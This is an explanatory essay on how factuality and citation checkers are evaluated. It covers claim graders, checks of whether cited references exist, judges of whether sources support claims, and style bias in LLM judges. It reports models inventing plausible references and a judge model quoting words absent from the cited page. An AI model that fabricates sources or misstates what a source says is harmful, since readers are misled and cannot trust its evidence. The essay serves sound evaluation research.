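SAFE agreed with human annotators 72% of the time and OpenAI's production grader did so 75% of the time, which looks low for tools meant to measure error rates below 10%. The usual reply is that the annotators were often wrong. Wei and colleagues re-examined 100 of the claims on which SAFE and the annotators disagreed, and judged SAFE right on 76 and the annotators right on 19. If the two were also right whenever they agreed, SAFE labelled about 93% of all the claims correctly and the annotators about 77%.

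The comparison was somewhat unfair to the annotators. They were asked to check claims against Wikipedia, while SAFE and the researchers who settled the disagreements could use the whole web. Annotators were following instructions when they marked a true claim as unsupported because Wikipedia didn't mention it. The result is therefore at least as much evidence that web search is a better source than Wikipedia as it is that a model is a better checker than a person.

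OpenAI makes a similar argument with less detail. After reviewing the disagreements by hand, it concluded that its grader tended to find more real errors than people had. This is possible, but it's hard to square with the published error rates. In the table above, the grader marked at most 12.9% of any model's claims as incorrect. If the validation sample was similar, errors that the grader reported and people missed could account for at most about 13 of the 25 points of disagreement. The other 12 or more would have to be cases where people reported an error and the grader didn't. The mismatch could be explained if the sample contained more errors than usual, or if the labels were finer than true and false, but OpenAI doesn't mention either.

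People also checked only the claims the grader had extracted, so an error in a sentence the grader skipped would not show up as a disagreement. A more convincing validation would give a sample of whole answers to specialists with enough time to look things up, hide the grader's labels from them, and have them mark every error they find. They would also recheck some of the claims on which people and the grader agreed, since both may have relied on the same mistaken page.

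## Checking that a cited source exists

A claim checker finds its own evidence, but many answers also offer references as evidence. Suppose the polished answer about Marie Curie ended with "Moreau, C. and Lindqvist, P. (2011). Radium, polonium and the first prize. *Annals of Nobel History*, 14, 201–219." Neither the article nor the journal exists. But the reference has the surnames, volume and page numbers that readers expect, and most readers won't look it up. Until someone does, it works as a mark of style, like a heading or a confident tone.

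Language models can write correctly formatted citations to sources that don't exist. Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, asked four models to write short academic paragraphs with references from memory. When the instructions also limited the references to certain recent years, fewer than 3% fell outside those years. But the share a checker could confirm as real dropped from 38.1% to 11.9% for Claude Sonnet and from 23.5% to 1.9% for GPT-4o. A grader that checked only format and dates would have passed nearly all of the references.

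In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) collected 69,557 references from ten models and classed 11.4% to 56.8% of them as invented, depending on the model. Naser also trained a program to separate invented references from real ones using only their text. Given one of each from a model it hadn't been trained on, the program would pick out the invented one about 83% of the time. Naser's description of invented references as nearly indistinguishable from real ones without a lookup is therefore a slight overstatement. The program is accurate enough to decide which references to check first, but it can't replace the check.

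### From a reference to a label

The checker that Zhao, Tang and Qian built works in four steps. First, it splits each reference into title, authors, venue (the journal or conference), year and DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers register for an article. Second, it looks up the DOI in Crossref, a registry of publications, and searches for the title in both Crossref and Semantic Scholar, a search engine for academic papers. Each title search returns up to five candidates. Third, it scores how well each candidate matches the reference:

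s = 0.60*t* + 0.20*a* + 0.15*y* + 0.05*v*

Here *t* is the similarity of the titles, *a* the overlap in authors' surnames and *v* the similarity of the venues, each from 0 to 1. The year score *y* is 1 for an exact match, 0.5 if the year is off by one and 0 otherwise. Fourth, the checker labels the reference "existing" if the score is at least 0.85, "fabricated" if it is below 0.60 or the searches return no results, and "unresolved" in between.

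The following cases show how the formula works. The similarity values are made up for illustration.

| Reference | *t* | *a* | *y* | *v* | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real paper, year off by one, wrong venue | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.875 | Existing |
| Real paper, one word of the title changed | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.94 | Existing |
| Real paper, another team's names | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | Unresolved |
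| Invented paper that resembles a real one | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.695 | Unresolved |
| Invented paper, a few common words in the title | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.45 | Fabricated |

Small differences in a checker's design can change how it labels a reference. Naser's checker gives the title a weight of 0.6 and the authors and year 0.2 each, ignores the venue, and confirms any reference that scores at least 0.80. The real paper with another team's names scores 0.80 on both checkers, but Naser's confirms it while the other leaves it unresolved. Rates of invented references from different checkers therefore aren't directly comparable.

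Zhao, Tang and Qian looked up 100 of the references by hand and agreed with the checker on 75.

| Checker's label | Existing, by hand | Unresolved, by hand | Fabricated, by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing | 31 | 1 | 0 |
| Unresolved | 4 | 15 | 16 |
| Fabricated | 2 | 2 | 29 |

Most of the disagreements behind the 75% agreement concern references that the checker left unresolved. Nearly half of these were invented, so the models' true rates of invention were probably higher than the share labelled fabricated. The checker didn't label any invented reference as existing, but it labelled two real works as fabricated. Those two errors have little effect on an average over thousands of references, but they would matter a lot to an author accused of inventing the works.

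### What benchmarks of checkers have found

*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) compares checkers on a shared collection of 2,526 references. Of these, 1,036 are correct, and each of the others has one of 14 types of error, such as a DOI that leads nowhere, the wrong venue or an entirely invented paper. The table gives results on the largest part of the collection.

| Checker | Faulty references caught (%) | Correct references flagged (%) |
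|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, from memory | 47.6 | 5.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, from memory | 91.6 | 16.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, from memory | 91.1 | 70.2 |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 96.7 | 47.8 |
| bibtex-updater | 82.0 | 5.1 |
| bibtex-updater, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.0 | 3.7 |

The combination in the last row did best. It first runs bibtex-updater, a rule-based program that searches databases, and then passes only the references bibtex-updater can't settle to Claude, which can search further. But Kim and colleagues developed bibtex-updater alongside the benchmark, so they treat the results in the last two rows as an upper bound.

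GPT-5.1's false alarm rate was 41.1% when it worked from memory, and access to databases didn't lower it. The model tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match, although each database lacks many real papers. Kim and colleagues tested this rule separately with a simple program that searched three databases for each title. The program wrongly flagged 72.9% of correct references when one missing match was enough, but 4.9% when all three databases had to lack the title. Requiring all three also reduced the share of faulty references it caught from 83.5% to 25.1%, because a real paper's title turns up even when the reference gives the wrong authors or venue. A good checker therefore also has to compare the reference with the record it finds.

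Models working from memory most often missed two types of error. The median model caught 52% of references that credited a real paper to another team, and 67% of those with a slightly altered title, such as "Attention Is All You Want" for "Attention Is All You Need". It caught at least 81% of every other main type. Of 72 faulty references that Kim and colleagues classified from published audits, 40 were entirely invented and only eight had one of these two errors. That low count is somewhat reassuring, but audits include only errors that somebody noticed, so these subtle types may be more common than it suggests.

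Models that work from memory can also mistake a new paper for a fake one. GPT-5.1's false alarm rate rose to 75.9% on papers from 2024 and 2025, many of which appeared after its training data ended. Claude Opus 4.7, which has more recent training data, flagged only 7.3% of these papers.

*CITECHECK* (Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes invented works from real works cited with wrong details. Its benchmark has 982 physics references. About a third are correct, a third have altered details and a third are invented. The checker searches the scholarly databases Crossref, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, then the web if these fail. A language model scores how well the reference matches the best record, from 0 to 10. Khajavi and colleagues set the score cut-offs on 190 references and tested them on the other 792. The F1 score was 98.3 for invented works but only 81.7 for real works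 with wrong details, because it is hard to tell a harmless variation from an error. Overall accuracy was 88.9%, compared with 70.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 working from memory and 81.6% for the same model with web search.

Whether a citation with the wrong venue counts as "hallucinated" depends on the definition, and Kim and colleagues found that the choice of definition changes which checker ranks first. It seems best to report wrong venues separately from nonexistent papers, as Khajavi and colleagues do, because a reader can usually still find a paper cited with the wrong venue.

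Results on artificial errors may not carry over to references as people write them. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CiteAudit*, used one set of 3,586 real references and 2,500 artificial fakes, and another of 2,889 real and 467 faulty references gathered from papers and preprints. GPT-5.2 flagged none of the real references in the first set but 1,379 (48%) of those in the second. The false alarm rate rose from 17% to 47% for GPTZero, a commercial detector, but fell from 94% to 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

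Shi and colleagues argue that their artificial fakes are realistic, because GPTZero caught 72% of the faulty references in both sets. But this comparison leaves out the real references, on which the results differed most. The artificial set started from official bibliographic records, which are tidier than authors' own reference lists. GPT-5.2 and GPTZero may therefore have been flagging untidiness, which would be a style bias in the checkers, although this wouldn't explain Claude's result. The checker that Shi and colleagues built was much steadier, catching 97% of the faulty references in the first set and 95% in the second, with false alarm rates of 4% and 5%.

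### Counting invented references in 111 million

Researchers can estimate how common invented references are without deciding whether each reference is real. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and PubMed Central, an archive of published biomedical research.

The first step was to search for each title in a combined index from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, which matched 95.1% of the references. A language model then removed items that weren't academic works, such as web pages, and corrected titles that the software had extracted badly. This left 1.54% unmatched, and a Google Scholar search reduced that further. Many of the references that remained unmatched were real, but went unfound because no index is complete and some titles were still garbled.

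The share of references with no match was fairly stable until late 2022, before most researchers had access to a chatbot, and then rose. Zhao, Wang and colleagues treat the earlier level as the method's ordinary error rate and count only the excess as invented. For example, if 1% of references had no match before 2023 and 1.4% have none now, a month with 100,000 references has about 400 invented ones. The method doesn't identify which of the 1,400 unmatched references are invented.

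By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. Assuming the trends continued to the end of the year, Zhao, Wang and colleagues estimate 146,932 invented references in these collections in 2025. That figure is less precise than it looks, because more than half of August's total came from PubMed Central, where they had checked a 10% sample of papers.

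The estimate also assumes that ordinary errors stayed at their old rate. If authors now cite more works that no index covers, some of the excess comes from real works. But the excess was larger in papers whose wording suggested more use of AI, which supports the main explanation. The estimate may also be too low, because it leaves out real titles with invented details and counts a title as real if Google Scholar shows several papers citing it, even if they all copied the same invented reference. A growing number of works appear in Google Scholar only because other papers cite them, so existence checks may become less reliable.

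Most of the increase came from papers with a few unmatched references among many good ones, rather than from papers full of invented ones. Existing safeguards missed most of the invented references. Zhao, Wang and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of those submitted to arXiv got past its moderators. In bioRxiv preprints that were later published in journals, 85.3% of the unmatched references remained in the published version.

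### When most flags are false

Conferences have begun to screen for invented references. ICLR (2026), a leading machine-learning conference that received 19,525 valid submissions, ran a program that extracted the references from each paper and searched for them in several databases and on the web. The organisers report a "significant false positive rate" but give no figure. For example, the program couldn't find some references because authors had translated foreign titles into English. At least three people therefore reviewed every paper with a flagged reference. The organisers rejected a paper without further review only if they had confirmed that a reference was invented, and the paper's authors could appeal.

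People need to review a checker's flags because invented references are rare, so even an accurate checker can flag more real references than invented ones. Suppose 1 reference in 200 is invented, and a checker catches 95% of the invented ones but also flags 5% of the real ones. Among 20,000 references, 100 are invented and 19,900 are real. The checker flags 95 of the invented references and 995 of the real ones, so only 95 of its 1,090 flags, or about 9%, are right.

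In general, if *p* is the share of references that are invented, *d* the share of those that the checker catches and *f* the share of real references that it flags,

share of flags that are right = *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

These numbers are realistic. The checker built by Shi and colleagues caught 95% of faulty references in their second set and flagged 5% of real ones. About 75% of its flags in that set were correct, but only because 14% of the references were faulty. A proportion of 1 in 200 is also plausible, because it falls between the audit's estimates for arXiv and SSRN.

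Catching more invented references would hardly help, because a checker that caught all of them would still be right in only 9% of its flags. To make half the flags right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.5%. At 5%, a paper with 50 references, none of them invented, has a 92% chance of getting at least one flag if the errors are independent.

### Leaving some references unresolved

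An existence checker needs a label for undecided cases, just as a claim checker does. In Kim and colleagues' test, bibtex-updater couldn't settle about 14% of the references. In the table above, these count as real. Counting them as faulty instead raises the catch rate from 82.0% to 98.7%, but it also raises the false-alarm rate from 5.1% to 14.0%. Neither choice is good, so a person should look up the undecided references.

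Kim and colleagues recommend flagging a reference only if every database lacks it or a record contradicts it, and having a person check any reference that is missing from just one database. They would also treat a flag as a reason for human review, not as a finding against the author. The reviewer should see the closest record and the fields that differ, so they can easily recognise a translated title or a missing middle name.

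How likely an unresolved reference is to be invented depends on where it came from. Nearly half of the unresolved references in Zhao, Tang and Qian's hand check were invented, but they came from models that invented many references. In a typical journal article, most unresolved references are probably real works that the databases lack. A developer who tests a model should therefore publish separate shares for existing, unresolved and fabricated references, along with the results of a hand check.

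False alarms become a bigger problem as models improve. If a model invents 30% of its references, about 89% of those flagged by the checker in the example are actually invented. If the model invents only 0.5%, the checker flags about 5.5% of its references, and a developer who published that number would overstate the true rate elevenfold. Subtracting the checker's false alarm rate, as the audit did, works only if the developer has measured that rate very accurately. If the developer assumed 5% false alarms when the true rate was 4.5%, the estimated share of invented references would fall to roughly zero.

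Looking up every flagged reference by hand is safer when a model seldom invents references. A test with 1,000 references would produce about 55 flags, which one person could check in a day, and would miss only about 5% of the invented references. The test would still measure only whether the sources exist, and a real source may not support the claim that cites it.

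## Checking that a cited source supports the claim

Language models answering questions about Colombian law cite laws that nearly always exist but often don't support the answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) had a judge check 5,140 numbered legal norms, such as statutes and articles, that 15 models cited in answers to 350 questions. Of these norms, 53.2% were correct, 45.2% were real but didn't support what the model had said, and 1.6% didn't exist. Even a perfect check of whether each norm existed would have caught only about 80 of the roughly 2,400 faulty citations.

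The models had no web access, so these figures measure how well they cite from memory. The share of correct citations ranged from 90.3% for GPT-5.4 to 23.1% for Nemotron 49B. GPT-5.4 was also the judge, which makes its own score less certain than the others. A legal team checked the norms in a sample of answers one by one. In 91% of cases, it agreed with the judge about whether an answer contained a faulty citation, and every disagreement was a fault the judge had missed. The true share of correct citations may therefore be somewhat below 53.2%.

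A citation thus has to pass a second test, citation support, which is whether the source backs the claim that cites it. This is harder than looking up a reference in a database, because the checker has to obtain the source, find the relevant passage, and decide whether it fully supports the claim.

### Early definitions and scores

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2023) gave the test a widely used definition in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. In their framework, AIS ("attributable to identified sources"), an evaluator first asks whether a statement is clear enough to understand, and then whether a typical reader would accept the sentence "According to this source, …" with the statement filled in. The source must support the statement, but the statement doesn't have to be true.

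*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) applied a similar test to four search engines that write answers. Human raters found that citations fully supported only 51.5% of the engines' sentences, and that 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they accompanied. The engines with less reliable citations tended to write answers that the raters found more fluent and useful.

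Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) automated the check with a benchmark called ALCE, in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*. In place of human raters, they used a model trained to decide whether one text follows from another. ALCE has two scores:

citation recall = (sentences that their cited passages, read together, fully support) / (all sentences)

citation precision = (citations that contribute) / (all citations)

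A citation contributes if its sentence is fully supported and either the citation supports the sentence by itself or the remaining citations don't support the sentence without it. Recall falls when a sentence lacks support, and precision also falls when a model adds irrelevant sources to a sentence that already has a good one.

### Faithfulness and groundedness

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, use a newer pair of scores for research reports:

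citation faithfulness = (supported claims) / (claims with at least one citation)

claim groundedness = (supported claims) / (all claims)

The following passage about Marie Curie shows how the two pairs differ. Suppose source A covers only the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics, source B covers only the 1911 prize in chemistry, and source C is a history of the Sorbonne. For simplicity, each sentence counts as one claim.

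| Sentence | Cites | What the sources say |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Curie shared the 1903 physics prize | A | A names her and the other winners |
| 2. She won the 1911 chemistry prize alone | B, C | B says so, and C doesn't mention the prize |
| 3. She won Nobel Prizes in two sciences | A, B | A confirms one prize and B the other |
| 4. She began teaching at the Sorbonne in 1906 | C | C says that she taught there but gives no date |
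| 5. She died in 1934 | None | – |

The sources fully support sentences 1, 2 and 3, so citation recall is 3/5, or 0.6. Four of the passage's six citations contribute (A in sentence 1, B in sentence 2, and both in sentence 3), so citation precision is 4/6, or 0.67. Faithfulness leaves out sentence 5, which has no citation, so it is 3/4, or 0.75. Groundedness includes sentence 5, so it is 3/5, or 0.6.

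Groundedness equals ALCE's recall here because each sentence is one claim. Faithfulness differs from precision because it counts claims instead of citations, so the useless citation of C in sentence 2 doesn't lower the faithfulness score. All five sentences are true, but that doesn't affect any of the scores.

A developer who reports only faithfulness can raise the score by citing less. Deleting the citation from sentence 4 raises faithfulness from 0.75 to 1 but leaves the reader with one fewer citation to check. Groundedness stays at 0.6.

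The two scores differ greatly in practice, as the table shows for four research agents on 101 general questions. An uncited claim can't count as supported because the judge has no source to read, so dividing groundedness by faithfulness gives a rough estimate of the share of claims with a citation.

| Agent | Faithfulness (%) | Groundedness (%) | Claims with a citation, estimated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
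| LangChain Open Deep Research | 72.5 | 39.7 | 55 |
| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | 71.7 | 56.4 | 79 |
| DR Tulu | 64.7 | 46.3 | 72 |
| OpenAI o4-mini Deep Research | 63.6 | 28.8 | 45 |

OpenAI's agent and DR Tulu are about equally faithful in their citations, but a reader can verify far more of what DR Tulu writes. Perplexity's and LangChain's agents also differ widely in groundedness despite nearly equal faithfulness.

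Faithfulness is undefined for a report without citations, because the formula divides zero by zero. When Chen and colleagues asked Perplexity's agent to reflect on its report and revise it, 68% of the revised reports had no citations at all. Average faithfulness fell by 56 to 67 points on the three sets of questions, so the scoring evidently counts such reports as zeros. That is reasonable from a reader's point of view, but it means a low score can come from either bad citations or missing ones.

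### What the judge has to do

The judge must first find the passage that might support the claim. To save money, Chen and colleagues have a small model summarise each web page, and the judge reads only the summary. If the summary leaves out the supporting sentence, a good citation fails. They compared their judge that grades coverage with human annotators but report no such check for this one, so it's hard to say how many of the failed citations are actually unsupported.

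The judge must then set aside what it already knows. Sentence 4 tests this well because Curie did begin teaching at the Sorbonne in 1906, and most language models have probably learned this. A judge that relies on memory will pass the citation even though source C gives no date. The AIS wording helps because "According to this history of the Sorbonne, Curie began teaching there in 1906" is false even though the date is right.

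Finally, the judge chooses a label, commonly from full support, partial support, no support and contradiction. Sentence 4 has partial support, because C confirms the teaching but not the year. If C had said that Curie started in 1908, the label would be contradiction. Whether partial support counts as a pass can matter more than any other design choice. In a study of medical answers, described below, 98% of one model's claims had at least partial support and 37% had full support.

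### Five judges, one set of answers

Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, tested how much the share of citations found unsupported depends on the judge. They gave five judges the same answers, which four open models had written from scientific papers using two published research systems and a simpler set-up. The most lenient judge found about 3% of the citations unsupported, and the strictest found up to 18%.

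The judges also disagreed about which citations were bad. Goo and colleagues compared three of them on 300 cited sentences. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, pairs of judges scored 0.90 to 0.96 on which citations were supported, but only 0.27 to 0.30 on which to flag. One judge accepted between 60% and 80% of the citations that another flagged. A developer who asks people to review flagged citations would send them largely different lists depending on the judge.

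On 208 human-labelled scientific claims from SciFact, the lenient judge accepted 90% of the supported claims but caught only 54% of the unsupported ones. The strictest judge accepted only 25% of the supported claims but caught 97% of the unsupported ones. Goo and colleagues conclude that much of the difference between 3% and 18% comes from strict judges rejecting good citations.

That is probably right, but the SciFact figures can't show how much. The judge rejected 75% of good citations on SciFact. If it had done the same with the research answers, it would have flagged most of their citations, but it flagged only 18%. SciFact is evidently much harder for this judge than the research answers, so we can't use its error rate there to correct the 18% figure.

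### Anchoring the judge to human labels

Goo and colleagues recommend anchoring the evaluation to "gold" labels, meaning labels that people have assigned. Their method doesn't need an accurate judge, only one that tends to give supported citations higher scores. A developer collects citations that people have marked as unsupported, has the judge score each one, and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. If there are *n* of them and the developer wants to catch a share *c* of bad citations, the cut-off is the score in position

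k = (n + 1) × c, rounded up

With 99 unsupported citations and a target of 90%, *k* is 90. The developer takes the 90th lowest score and flags every new citation that scores at or below it. This meets the target if a new unsupported citation is of the same kind as the 99 labelled ones, because its score is then equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions among theirs, and 90 of those positions lead to a flag.

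The guarantee held when Goo and colleagues tested it on labelled data they had set aside. When they aimed to catch 90% of bad citations, they had to flag only about 3% of the citations from one research system, OpenScholar, and 6% from another, PaperQA2.

But the condition about "the same kind" is hard to meet. The unsupported examples used to set the cut-off paired each claim with an unrelated passage from the same paper, and the judge rejected these easily. In real mistakes, the cited passage is usually on the right topic but doesn't make the specific point. On SciFact's unsupported claims, which are more like real mistakes, the cut-off set to catch 90% caught 37%. Resetting it with harder examples restores the guarantee but gives people more flags to review. A developer therefore needs labelled mistakes from the system under test, which are slow to collect when mistakes are rare.

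### The right case but the wrong page

*Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) tested how well model judges catch such close mistakes by introducing them deliberately. It used about 2,000 citations from American court opinions and 750 from legal briefs, the written arguments that lawyers submit to courts. Verma changed some citations to point to an unrelated case and others to point to a different page of the same case. The judge received the paragraph with the citation and the text of the cited page, so it didn't have to search for anything. Fourteen model configurations served as judges, and the table shows results for five of them on court opinions.

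| Judge | Wrong case caught (%) | Wrong page caught (%) | Valid citations flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8 | 60.6 | 34.9 |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 99.8 | 59.8 | 13.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7 | 56.3 | 11.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.6 | 38.4 | 11.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.2 | 36.5 | 4.1 |

Every judge caught nearly all the wrong cases, but none caught much more than 60% of the wrong pages. They did better on briefs, where they caught 52% to 83% of the wrong pages. Some of the misses may be labeling errors, because another page of the same case can also support the claim. But three legal analysts checked a small sample and agreed with the intended labels 84% to 88% of the time, so there are too few doubtful labels to explain a miss rate of 40% or more.

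In one example, a court opinion quoted an earlier case as saying that statements must be analysed in context. Verma changed the page number from 364 to 371, and page 371 is about competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation anyway and quoted a sentence about context that isn't on the page. It also attributed words to the cited page that weren't there in about two-thirds of the altered citations it missed. Someone who read GPT-5's explanation but not the page would probably find the explanation convincing.

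An ordinary text search could catch many of these mistakes without a judge. When a missed citation included a direct quotation, the quoted words were absent from the cited page 92% of the time.

Verma also tested a stricter prompt, telling the judges to look for quoted words and not to accept a page just because it was on the right topic. The share of wrong pages that GPT-4.1 caught in court opinions rose from 38.4% to 66.2%, but the share of valid citations it flagged also rose, from 11.2% to 22.7%. Verma concludes that the prompt made the judges more sceptical in general rather than more selective. This is too pessimistic about some of them. Claude Opus 4.6 caught 15 percentage points more of the wrong pages and flagged only one point more of the valid citations.

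### Asking for quotes instead of links

Another approach makes judging easier by requiring the answering model to quote its evidence. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models 222 artificial questions about four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. The models had to follow each claim with a passage copied word for word from a guideline, and a program checked that the passage appeared there. A judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then received only the question, the claim and the quotes, and chose one of the four labels.

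The last column of the table also includes claims whose missing evidence the judge model found in the guideline sections the answering model had read.

| Model | Claims with a genuine quote (%) | Fully supported by the quotes (%) | Fully supported after a further search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1 | 78.3 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 92.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 37.1 | 85.1 |
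| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5 | 24.9 | 38.6 |

Claude Opus 5 almost always quoted accurately, but its quotes were often too short. For example, it wrote that a patient should be advised about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily from the 12th week of pregnancy, but its quote supported only the dose and the purpose, not the starting week. Most of its incompletely supported claims were like this, and the missing evidence was usually in the guideline. Its low score therefore mainly reflects incomplete quoting rather than inaccuracy. Incomplete quotes are still a problem for a doctor who has no time to open the guideline, which is the situation Zhang and colleagues had in mind.

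The judge, DeepSeek, agreed closely with two people who labelled 70 of the cases without seeing its verdicts. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two graders agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree, was 0.86 with one person and 0.81 with the other. Both people helped write the study, so labels from people outside it would be more convincing. But the high agreement is plausible, since comparing a sentence with a short quote leaves less room for error than searching a long page. Two alternative judges agreed with DeepSeek less closely, with kappas of 0.79 and 0.65.

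### When the judge trusts an incomplete record

A source can support a claim and still mislead the reader because a newer document has replaced it. Developers sometimes give the judge a record of replacements to help it notice this. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested what happens when that record is incomplete. Their test concerns whether a document is still in force rather than whether it supports a claim, but it is relevant to any judge that receives both a text and someone else's finding about it.

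Shah and colleagues used 48 technical standards for the internet, each of which a later standard had replaced. For each one, an answer cited the old standard as if it were current. The four judges could read the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, with any direct statement of the replacement removed. With a correct record of each standard's status, each judge caught 47 or 48 of the 48 faults. Shah and colleagues then deleted half of the replacements from the record, so that it listed 24 replaced standards as "in force". The table shows how many of those 24 faults each judge caught.

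| Judge | Texts only | Texts and incomplete record | The same, with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

All four judges did worse with the record than without it, and they did not comment on most of the faults they missed. Changing "in force" to "no replacement recorded", which was true, helped only slightly. Telling the judges that the record might omit some replacements brought three of them back to about their earlier level, but it also brought back their false alarms. GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged 8 of 48 standards that a later document had updated but not replaced. It had flagged the same number without a record and none when it relied on the record.

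The warning thus seems to have made the judges ignore the record rather than weigh it against the texts. Shah and colleagues studied only four judges and one kind of document, but their result is a reason to be cautious about telling a support judge that a citation has already passed an existence check. A developer can have a program look up the record separately, then compare its finding with the judge's.

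### Claims that need more than one source

Sentence 3 in the passage about Curie cites sources A and B, which together show that she won prizes in two sciences, though neither shows it alone. A judge that reads one source at a time fails both citations. The sentence then counts as unsupported, and the passage's faithfulness drops from 0.75 to 0.5.

FACT, the citation half of DeepResearch Bench, checks each citation by itself, which can distort published results. In *A Tale of Two Graphs*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026) built a research agent with a component that finds connections between sources, and tested it with and without that component. With GPT-5 as the underlying model, citation accuracy under FACT was 57.6% with the component and 61.2% without it. When they sampled 20 cases and let the judge read all the sources for a claim together, accuracy was 90.5% with the component and 90.4%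 without it.

The comparison suggests that checking each citation on its own penalised the agent for combining sources. It doesn't show that the checking method accounts for the whole rise from about 60% to 90%, since the lower figures come from the full benchmark and the higher from 20 cases. Shi and colleagues also had a reason to look for a more lenient measure, because their component had lowered the official score.

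When the sources are read together, a claim with one good source and four irrelevant ones passes, so a model can add irrelevant citations without penalty. ALCE addresses this by judging the sources together for recall and then removing each in turn for precision. This method can still mark useful citations as useless when sources overlap. Suppose sentence 3 cited two pages about the physics prize and one about the chemistry prize. Neither physics page supports the sentence alone, and removing either one leaves it supported, so ALCE would count both as useless. Precision would be 1/3, although the sentence needs one of the two physics pages.

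A judge must also decide whether the sources together support the claim. For example, an answer might claim that a drug prevents strokes, citing one paper that finds the drug lowers blood pressure and another that finds high blood pressure causes strokes. Each paper supports a step in the argument, but neither tested whether the drug prevents strokes, and it might have other effects that cancel the benefit. The right label is partial support, but a judge that checks only whether every part of the claim appears somewhere in the sources may well choose full support.

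### Do users notice?

Users don't seem to penalize poor support when they vote. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected more than 24,000 conversations with AI systems that search the web, along with about 12,000 votes between pairs of answers. *Search Arena* reports that users tended to prefer answers with more citations, even when the cited pages didn't directly support the claims. The study is observational, so answers with more citations may also have been better in ways that the analysis missed. The result is still plausible, because users can see the number of citations at a glance but have to open each page to check whether it supports the claim.

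Style control could include the number of citations as another feature, ideally with separate terms for citations that support the text and those that don't. But separating the two would require a support judge to check the citations in every answer that received a vote.

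## Can a judge ignore style when told to?

The designs described so far differ in how much they rely on the judge's prompt. If a judge can ignore style when told to, a developer can get a usable accuracy score by writing a careful prompt. Otherwise, the developer has to keep style from affecting the score in some other way, such as by checking claims against evidence one at a time.

A judge may score a wrong answer too highly because it misses the error, or because it notices the error but lets the pleasant presentation outweigh it. Instructions about style can fix only the second problem. Most experiments don't separate the two, so their results are harder to interpret than a reader would expect from their titles.

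### Judges instructed to keep five criteria apart

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, gave judges unusually explicit instructions. They used the questions from Arena-Hard-Auto but wrote a new prompt that required the judge to compare two answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then give an overall verdict. They instructed the judge not to favour longer answers and to keep the criteria separate, but did not specify how to weigh them.

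The tested models were mostly versions of Llama 3 8B trained in different ways. For each criterion, Feuer and colleagues calculated how closely the models' scores on that criterion followed their overall scores. The table gives the average for four judges: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Criterion | Correlation with the overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
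| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

A correlation of 0.999 does not prove that style decided the verdicts. It was calculated across models, and a model with better training may improve in style and correctness together. The judge also gave its scores and its verdict in the same reply, so a good overall impression could have raised the style score rather than the reverse. In 12,000 of GPT-4o's judgments, the scores for correctness, completeness and style all depended about equally on one shared factor, although correctness also varied partly on its own.

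A second experiment is better evidence of cause because it changed the answers. Feuer and colleagues applied one change at a time to all of the highest-scoring model's answers and had GPT-4o mini judge them again.

| Change to every answer | Loss of score (%) |
|---|---|
| Repetitive vocabulary | 8 |
| One fact made wrong | 13 |
| Text compressed as far as possible | 63 |
| Rude, sarcastic tone | 96 |

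These judges penalized the factual errors less than the compression or the sarcasm. A model with a score of 40 would drop to about 35 with the factual errors, 15 with the compression and 2 with the sarcasm.

But the comparison exaggerates the difference, because the changes were not equally large. In the published example, the factual error reverses one line of advice in a long plan for building a chatbot, while the sarcastic version mocks the user in almost every line. The judge's prompt also called for a friendly tone, so some penalty for sarcasm was justified, though not 96%. And the instructions for compressing the answers included removing "helpful tips", so the short versions may have lost useful content. A fairer test would have introduced many factual errors. The small penalty for a single error also doesn't show whether the judge missed the error or gave it little weight.

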